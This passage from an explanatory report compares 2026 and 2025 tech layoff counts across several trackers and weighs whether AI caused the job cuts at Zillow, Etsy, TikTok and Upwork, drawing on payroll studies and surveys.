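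The tracker is global, so the 125,759 are not all American workers. Free Press Journal reported that Oracle was laying off around 3,000 people in India in September. IEEE ComSoc's *184K global tech layoffs in 2025 to date* (2025), which uses a different count, attributes about two-thirds of the 2025 cuts to US companies, though some of those jobs may have been abroad. A tracker limited to US workers could cross earlier or later, depending on how the foreign share changed between the two years.

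The 2026 total also depends on when companies announce their cuts. Amazon's 16,000 cuts in January followed about 14,000 in late 2025, in what Mullick describes as one restructuring. If Amazon had announced them all in 2025, that year's total would have been about 138,600 and the 2026 total on 6 August would have been about 109,800, so 2026 would not yet have passed 2025.

Layoffs can also take effect months after they are announced. Zillow's Washington workers stayed on the payroll until October. LinkedIn announced 70 layoffs in California late in 2026 that will take effect over a period ending in July 2027, according to KQED's *Bay Area Tech Companies Slash 447 Jobs in Silicon Valley* (2026). A count based on people's last day would reach any given total later than one based on announcements.

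### Other counts for the same months

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, publishes the best-known monthly count of job cuts announced by US employers. Its *Challenger Report July 2026* (2026) put tech cuts at 149,023 from January to July, up 67% from 89,251 in the same months of 2025.

Challenger's US count is higher than a worldwide one because it counts planned cuts, using the figure the employer announces even when the cuts will take several years. The exchange operator CME Group (2025) warned in its guide to the data that Challenger doesn't separate layoffs from attrition, where a company doesn't replace people who leave. The count also includes buyouts, which accounted for 9,819 cuts across all industries by July.

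Challenger lists layoffs under either the location of the jobs or the company's headquarters, depending on the announcement, which probably inflates some local figures. It counted 40,450 cuts across all industries in Washington State by July. State filings showed just over 4,000 layoffs in the state's information sector by mid-May (Nickelsburg, 2026, *Washington state tech layoffs are second highest in the country*). The two figures cover different industries and months, but the gap is large enough to suggest that Challenger counted many jobs located elsewhere as Washington cuts because the companies are based near Seattle.

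By Challenger's count, tech job cuts announced in 2026 had not yet passed the 2025 full-year total when the August headlines appeared. That total was 155,445, according to CME Group, about 6,400 more than employers had announced by the end of July 2026. Employers then announced an average of about 7,500 cuts a month until October, so the 2026 total probably passed 2025's in late August or September.

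TrueUp, another tracker, gives much higher figures. *Tech Layoffs 2026* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that by 23 October TrueUp had counted 196,349 people affected, including non-technical jobs and cuts that companies had announced but not completed. The recruitment firm Index.dev (2026) gave a 2025 total of 245,953 people in 783 layoffs. The size of that total suggests that it comes from TrueUp. If so, 2026 had still not passed 2025 on TrueUp's measure in early December. The 783 layoffs, compared with 278 companies on Layoffs.fyi, also suggest that TrueUp covers many more companies, though one company can have several layoffs.

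The research firm Revelio Labs has a much lower estimate. Its chief economist, Lisa Simon, told Nickelsburg in May that US tech layoffs were running at about 6,000 a month, up from an average of 2,000 between 2015 and 2019. Seven months at that rate would total 42,000, less than a third of Challenger's figure. Revelio's estimate covers US layoffs, so it should leave out the foreign jobs and some of the long-term plans that add to the announced total.

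| Count | What it covers | 2026 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layoffs.fyi | Tech layoffs worldwide | 125,759 by 6 August | 122,606 in the full year |
| Challenger, Gray & Christmas | Tech cuts announced by US employers | 149,023 by the end of July | 89,251 by the end of July; 155,445 in the full year |
| TrueUp | Tech layoffs, including announced cuts | 196,349 by 23 October | 245,953 in the full year (probably TrueUp's figure) |
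| Revelio Labs | US tech layoffs | About 6,000 a month in spring | – |

*Global tech sector records over 1.63 lakh layoffs this year to date* (IANS, 2026) gives another count of 163,427 layoffs worldwide by 8 August, 30% more than Layoffs.fyi had two days earlier. A statement such as "tech layoffs have passed last year's total" therefore means little without the tracker and the date.

### How 2026 compares with 2023

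Tech layoffs peaked in 2023, after companies hired heavily during the pandemic. According to IEEE ComSoc, Layoffs.fyi counted 262,682 that year, more than twice as many as in 2025.

| Year | Workers laid off (Layoffs.fyi) | Companies | Average per company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 262,682 | More than 1,180 | About 220 |
| 2024 | 152,922 | 551 | 278 |
| 2025 | 122,606 | 278 | 441 |
| 2026, to 2 September | 123,305 | 289 | 427 |
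| 2026, to early December | About 162,000 | – | – |

Far fewer companies are cutting jobs than in 2023, but their cuts are larger on average. The total therefore depends more on a few big employers than it used to, which is one reason a single revision could nearly erase 2026's lead over 2025.

By Challenger's count, 2026 looks much more like the peak year. US tech employers announced 146,254 cuts from January to July 2023, according to CME Group (2024), slightly fewer than in the same months of 2026. The two counts differ perhaps because Layoffs.fyi includes startups and foreign companies, many of which cut jobs in 2023. Challenger's figures may more closely reflect large American companies, which were making very big cuts in 2026.

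### The count by December

On 8 December, KQED put the Layoffs.fyi total at about 162,000 and TrueUp's at about 224,000. The Layoffs.fyi total was about 32% above its 2025 figure, so a correction like August's would no longer change which year was higher. It had passed the 2024 total but was still about 100,000 below the 2023 total.

Layoffs had slowed since the summer. The Layoffs.fyi total grew by about 12,000 a month after 2 September, compared with 15,000 a month before then. Challenger's figures show a sharper slowdown when compared with the year before. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) counts 178,450 tech cuts through November, up only 16% on 2025. Subtracting the totals through July leaves about 29,400 cuts from August to November, less than half of the 64,300 in the same months of 2025.

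Tech was also an exception among US industries. Across the economy, employers announced 41% fewer job cuts from January to July than a year earlier. Most of the drop came from the federal government, which had made enormous cuts in 2025, but announced cuts outside government and tech fell too, by 28%. Fewer people also filed for unemployment benefits in the week the tech headlines appeared, according to CBS News' *Job cuts plunge to a 2-year low despite AI fears, economic shocks* (2026).

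These trackers count job cuts but not hires, so they don't measure how many people work in tech. A company that lays off 500 people and hires 600 adds 500 to the Layoffs.fyi total, even though it has grown. Amazon made some of the largest cuts of 2026, but in May it still had more job openings than any other employer in Washington State.

Simon thought the slowdown in hiring mattered more than the layoffs, and said the hiring rate was falling every month. Challenger reported that tech employers announced plans to hire 17,231 people from January to July, up from 5,510 a year earlier. That increase doesn't necessarily contradict Simon, because most companies don't announce ordinary hiring, so the plans cover only a small part of it. Layoff totals also leave out jobs that companies decide not to create, such as the hires Zillow cancelled in August.

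## Did AI cause these cuts?

AI was probably not the main cause of the cuts at Zillow or Etsy. There is no public evidence that software took over the work of the people they laid off, and cost control and reorganisation can explain the cuts at both companies. AI may still have influenced how many engineers the two companies thought they needed. It is most plausible that AI directly replaced workers at TikTok's Nashville office, because TikTok was automating moderation elsewhere, but the joint venture has not said who or what took over the work.

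### Four meanings of "caused by AI"

People use the phrase for at least four different things, and each needs different evidence.

The plainest meaning of "AI caused these cuts" is that software now does the work of the people who lost their jobs. Suppose a company has 100 people answering routine customer questions, installs a chatbot and keeps 30 of them. To show that the chatbot replaced the other 70, one would need to know which questions it answers, whether customers still ask as many, and whether contractors or another office took over the work.

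AI can also let fewer people produce the same amount. If engineers become 30% more productive, ten can do what 13 did before, even though no tool can do an engineer's whole job. Comparing finished work per person before and after the layoffs would provide good evidence of this. Employers may also cut jobs before productivity rises. Lisa Simon of Revelio Labs told Nickelsburg that companies seemed to be "betting" on people becoming much more productive with AI. In that case AI would be a cause of the layoffs even if the bet failed, but confirming it would require seeing the companies' internal plans.

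A third possibility is that the company moves money or posts to AI projects. When Meta laid off staff in May 2026, its head of human resources, Janelle Gale, told employees that the restructuring would improve efficiency and support continued investment in AI, according to Downtown Bellevue's *Meta Cuts 699 Bellevue Jobs Amid Wider Washington Layoffs* (2026). The people laid off in such cases may do work that AI cannot do. If a company is shifting resources this way, its budgets and hiring records should show spending on AI rising as the wage bill falls.

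Finally, AI can change a company's market. A website that depends on visitors from search engines may lose them if chatbots answer their questions directly. If this caused the layoffs, traffic or orders should have fallen beforehand, and fallen most in the parts of the business that compete with AI.

### Zillow

Zillow has not named any task that software took over from the 500 people. It told Washington State that some of the layoffs involved relocating or contracting out work, which suggests that other people would do that work.

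A productivity effect is harder to rule out. Wacksman said Zillow's teams were adding 30% to 40% more code, and more than a third of the jobs on the Washington list were in product and engineering. A company trying to control costs might well decide it could manage with fewer engineers. But the most common title on the list was senior product manager, and Zillow published no figures for finished work per engineer.

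There is little sign that Zillow was shifting money from wages to AI. It spends money running AI models, but it also laid off machine learning staff, and it spent far more buying back its own shares than it will save on wages.

AI had not clearly damaged Zillow's market either. Traffic to its apps and sites fell 2% in the second quarter, to an average of 239 million unique users a month, according to Online Marketplaces' *Zillow Q2 2026* (2026). Some home shoppers may have switched to chatbots, but a weak housing market could also explain a fall that small, and revenue grew by 18%. RISMedia reported that when investors asked Wacksman whether Google's new home listings in mobile search had hurt Zillow, he said they had made no measurable difference. He had an interest in saying so, but the revenue figures support him.

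### Etsy

At Etsy, AI most clearly influenced which skills the company wanted. Patel Goyal told staff that as their tools evolved, "the skills we need, the ways we work together" would have to evolve too, according to Human Resources Director's *Not AI-driven*. Etsy was cutting product and engineering jobs while planning to strengthen its machine learning team, so it was probably moving at least a few jobs to AI work.

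It is unknown how many of Etsy's 220 job cuts resulted from its plans for AI. If Etsy later filled 60 of those posts with machine learning specialists, it would be fair to say that up to 60 people lost their jobs because of those plans. If it filled only five that way, AI would have been a minor part of the reorganisation. Job advertisements and a breakdown of headcount by team would help settle this.

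Etsy did not claim that software had replaced anyone, and it gave no productivity figures. AI-generated listings had put off some buyers and sellers, but sales had grown for three quarters before the layoffs, and checking listings more strictly creates work for a marketplace.

### TikTok

TikTok planned to give part of its Dublin staff's work to AI, and many of the people in Nashville did similar work. That makes it plausible that AI replaced them, but the joint venture had other reasons to close the office. The venture had new owners, and the office was much too large for 250 people.

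The joint venture could answer the question by publishing how many US videos its moderators reviewed before and after the closure, and how many its software removed without human review. It would also need to say whether contractors or other offices took on more of the work.

TikTok cut 75 jobs in Bellevue from a shopping business that was growing quickly, so AI had not obviously reduced demand. Some of those workers may have done tasks that software can now do, such as detecting fraud, but nothing the company said about the layoffs suggests this.

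| Meaning | Zillow | Etsy | TikTok, Nashville | TikTok, Bellevue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software now does the work | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible | Little evidence |
| Fewer people can produce the same | Possible | Possible | Possible | Little evidence |
| Money or posts move to AI | Little evidence | Likely for some posts | Little evidence | Little evidence |
| AI changed the market | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
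| **Most likely main cause** | Cost control | Reorganisation, with higher profit margins as a second aim | Bringing work into fewer offices | Reorganisation of the shop |
| **Confidence in that cause** | Fairly high | Moderate | Low | Low |

### Why companies might exaggerate or play down AI

A company can present a layoff to investors as progress, rather than a sign of trouble, if it attributes the layoff to AI instead of weak sales. Investors have sometimes rewarded enthusiasm for AI. Shares in the shoe company Allbirds rose about 600% after it announced a move into AI, according to CBS News' *AI emerges as a top cause of layoffs*. But Allbirds was changing its whole business, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors react when an established company attributes job cuts to AI.

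Companies also have reasons not to mention AI when they cut jobs. Employees may be reluctant to use AI tools that they think cost their colleagues their jobs, customers may be angry, and the cuts may draw legal scrutiny. In July 2026, Fortune published a report that 26 Meta employees had accused Mark Zuckerberg of using AI to target layoffs at people on medical, parental or family leave. Their complaint was about how Meta chose people, not whether software could do their jobs, but it shows why a company might avoid mentioning AI when it discusses layoffs.

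Zillow seems to have had more to gain from crediting AI than from denying its role. Wacksman had told investors in May that Zillow was "rapidly becoming an AI-native company", The Next Web reported, and Zillow's share price had fallen sharply. Attributing the 500 job cuts to AI would have fitted that message, which makes Zillow's denial somewhat more believable. But Zillow may also have had a reason to deny AI's role, because it was retraining its remaining staff to use AI and needed their cooperation.

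Etsy had stronger reasons to play down AI. Its sellers make a living from handmade goods, and many were already unhappy about AI-generated listings. Etsy also wanted to keep and recruit people who could work with AI. But Patel Goyal made the denial in a memo, and Etsy published part of it, so a plainly false statement could have caused trouble with shareholders as well as staff.

Neither company had a drop in sales to cover up by blaming the layoffs on AI. Both denied only that AI "drove" the layoffs, which a manager could honestly say even after deciding that AI tools made a smaller team workable. The denials are therefore decent evidence against AI as the main cause, but weak evidence against it as a contributing one.

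### Upwork, a company that did name AI

Upwork, a marketplace where businesses hire freelancers, cut about 151 people, or 24% of its staff, on 7 May 2026. Its chief executive, Hayden Brown, told employees in a memo that with AI, "smaller, differently resourced teams in product and engineering can make a bigger impact", according to Layoffcheck's *Upwork Layoffs*. As evidence, Brown cited Upwork's strong performance in 2025, after an earlier round of layoffs.

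Barchart reported that demand on Upwork had slowed from late February, and that management blamed both economic uncertainty and faster adoption of AI, which was reducing lower-value freelance work. Business from larger customers and AI-related projects was still growing. Upwork lowered its revenue forecast for the year but raised its forecast for adjusted EBITDA.

The memo to staff therefore covered only the more flattering of AI's effects on the company. AI may have let Upwork manage with fewer engineers, but it was also taking away some of the work on which Upwork earns fees. In its announcement, Upwork described its aims more conventionally, as a more efficient operating model and profitable growth. It expected $16 million to $23 million in charges, or roughly $106,000 to $152,000 for each job cut.

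Upwork had also made a very similar cut without giving AI as the reason. In October 2024 it laid off 21% of its staff to "flatten and streamline" the organisation and expected to save $60 million a year, according to Allwork.Space (2024). This shows that Upwork would cut a fifth of its staff for ordinary reasons while making a profit. The new explanation may still be true, because AI tools had improved by 2026.

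Other companies still give the older explanation. Patreon, which lets people pay creators for their work, laid off 93 employees, a fifth of its staff, while calling its business "healthy and strong". Its chief executive, Jack Conte, said the company was "flattening the organization", 404 Media reported. Patel Goyal told Etsy's staff something similar.

Investors did not reward Upwork for naming AI as a reason for its cuts. Its shares fell about 17% after the announcement, according to Layoffcheck. The weaker revenue forecast is the more likely cause, so the fall does not show that investors disliked the explanation.

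### How many job cuts do employers attribute to AI?

US employers gave AI as the reason for 142,393 job cuts from January to November 2026, or 21% of all the cuts they announced, though the monthly numbers varied widely. They attributed 160% more cuts to AI than in the same months of 2025, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026), which used Challenger's figures.

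| Month in 2026 | All announced cuts | AI-attributed cuts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 83,387 | 21,490 | 26% |
| May | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| August | 52,881 | 3,462 | 7% |
| September (from the running totals) | 43,281 | 3,961 | 9% |
| October | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |

The May figure was the highest since Challenger began tracking AI as a reason for job cuts in 2023, according to Fox Business' *AI remains top reason for US job cuts for third straight month* (2026). By October the monthly figure had fallen by 97%. The count depends heavily on which large employers announce layoffs in a given month and how they explain them, so the drop doesn't mean that AI became less able to do people's work.

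One company's four-year target may account for a large part of the job cuts that Challenger attributed to AI in November. Procter & Gamble, which is based in Ohio, said it would cut 20% to 30% of its product supply jobs by 2030, partly because of AI, Human Resources Director reported. Challenger counted 15,790 cuts in Ohio that month, up from 1,380 a year earlier, and Procter & Gamble probably accounts for most of them. The effect on the AI total depends on whether Challenger listed the company's plan under AI.

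Zillow, Etsy and TikTok made their cuts in August 2026, when few employers were blaming AI. The *Challenger Report August 2026* (Challenger, Gray & Christmas, 2026) lists restructuring as the most common reason for job cuts that month, with 16,173 cuts, and AI as the fourth most common. The three companies cut about 1,045 US and overseas jobs in August, excluding those in Dublin. If all three had blamed AI, the number of cuts attributed to AI that month could have been up to 30% higher.

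Challenger also seems to list each cut under a single reason, since the August categories add up exactly to the total. This works poorly for layoffs with several causes. If an employer names AI, high costs and weak demand, Challenger may count the whole cut under AI or none of it.

Some of the cuts now listed under AI would probably have had a different label in 2025, which may explain part of the growth since then. Fortune (2025) reported that from January to July 2025, employers attributed 10,375 cuts to AI and another 20,219 to "technological updates", a category that included automation and AI. In the first eight months of 2026, the remaining technology categories contained 1,365 cuts. Comparing January to July in both years, cuts listed under AI alone rose almost elevenfold. With the technology categories added in both years, the increase is less than fourfold, which is still large.

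New York's layoff notices also give little support to these figures, because none of the companies that filed them in the first year blamed automation.

### What payroll data and surveys show

Payroll records are better evidence than announcements because they show whom companies employ. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University studied millions of US workers using data up to July 2025 from ADP, a large payroll company. They compared jobs that AI could greatly affect, such as software development and customer service, with jobs it could affect little. They adjusted for changes that affected everyone at a given company.

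After generative AI came into wide use, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to less exposed jobs. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks rather than to help them work.

The main objection is that something other than AI may have hurt the same occupations at the same time. Technology companies hired too many software developers during the pandemic, and then interest rates rose. Controlling for company-wide trouble does not solve this problem if a company stops hiring developers but keeps hiring salespeople. A company with too many developers may also find it easiest to stop recruiting beginners, which would look much like an effect of AI.

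Broader studies found smaller effects. *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), from the Yale Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution, measured how quickly Americans were moving between types of job and found no discernible disruption in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The mix of jobs was changing slightly faster than in the early years of the internet, but the change had begun before ChatGPT. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, linked surveys of 25,000 workers in Denmark, in 11 occupations exposed to AI, to official employment records. It ruled out average effects on pay or hours larger than about 1%.

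These results do not directly contradict the Stanford study. Young people in a few occupations are a small part of the workforce, so a serious loss of jobs among new software developers might barely change a national average.

Few employers reported AI layoffs when researchers asked them directly. In a Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey in 2025, about 1% of service companies in the region said they had laid off workers because of AI in the previous six months, and about 13% expected to in the next six. Employers may not have answered honestly, though they had less reason to impress investors in a survey than in a press release.

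The picture was similar in 2026. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour data company Lightcast, said "we are not seeing" mass replacement of workers by AI in the data, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November instead of adding the expected 90,000, but unemployment fell to 4%, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Figures for the whole economy cannot show whether AI affected a few hundred product managers and engineers.

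The layoffs at Zillow only partly fit the Stanford pattern. Software engineering is one of the occupations most exposed to AI, but the study found losses among beginners, and most of the people on Zillow's Washington list were senior. Etsy did not disclose the ages or ranks of the people it laid off, and neither did TikTok in Nashville.

Zillow's cancelled hiring may fit better, because the jobs it decided not to create could have included many entry-level ones. But Zillow did not say what those jobs were, and a company expecting a weak housing market would have cancelled some of them even without AI.

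The 2025 studies may also be out of date. AI coding tools improved considerably in the year after the Stanford data ended, and companies might now be able to use them for work that once needed an experienced engineer.

### Could AI have mattered despite the denials?

The best argument that AI caused these cuts starts with the jobs Zillow and Etsy eliminated, many of which were in product and engineering, where employees already used AI tools daily. Wacksman brought up the layoffs while answering a question about AI and faster engineers. Patel Goyal said AI was changing the skills Etsy needed. When managers at the two companies decided how many engineers to keep, they probably considered how much more each could do with AI.

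On this view, investors and rising costs gave the companies a motive to cut, and AI made them less worried about the consequences. Without AI, Zillow might have laid off 400 people instead of 500. Both companies could then truthfully say that AI had not driven the layoffs, even though some people lost their jobs because of it. The argument is plausible, but it depends on a productivity gain that neither company has publicly measured and a link to the layoffs that neither has acknowledged.

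Ordinary business reasons explain the cuts with fewer assumptions than AI does. Zillow had promised investors in May that its spending growth would ease, and it expected a weaker housing market. Etsy had a new chief executive who wanted to reorganise before planning for 2027. It had also cut almost the same share of its staff in 2023, when AI tools were much less capable. Product and engineering jobs are also an obvious place to save money, with or without AI.

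Magrini thought workplace AI projects should start from a specific problem and measure whether AI solves it better. Human Resources Director added that if a company cannot say which work its plan redesigns, the plan looks much like plain cost cutting. Zillow and Etsy did not name any such work when they announced their layoffs. TikTok named some in Dublin, but not in Nashville or Bellevue.
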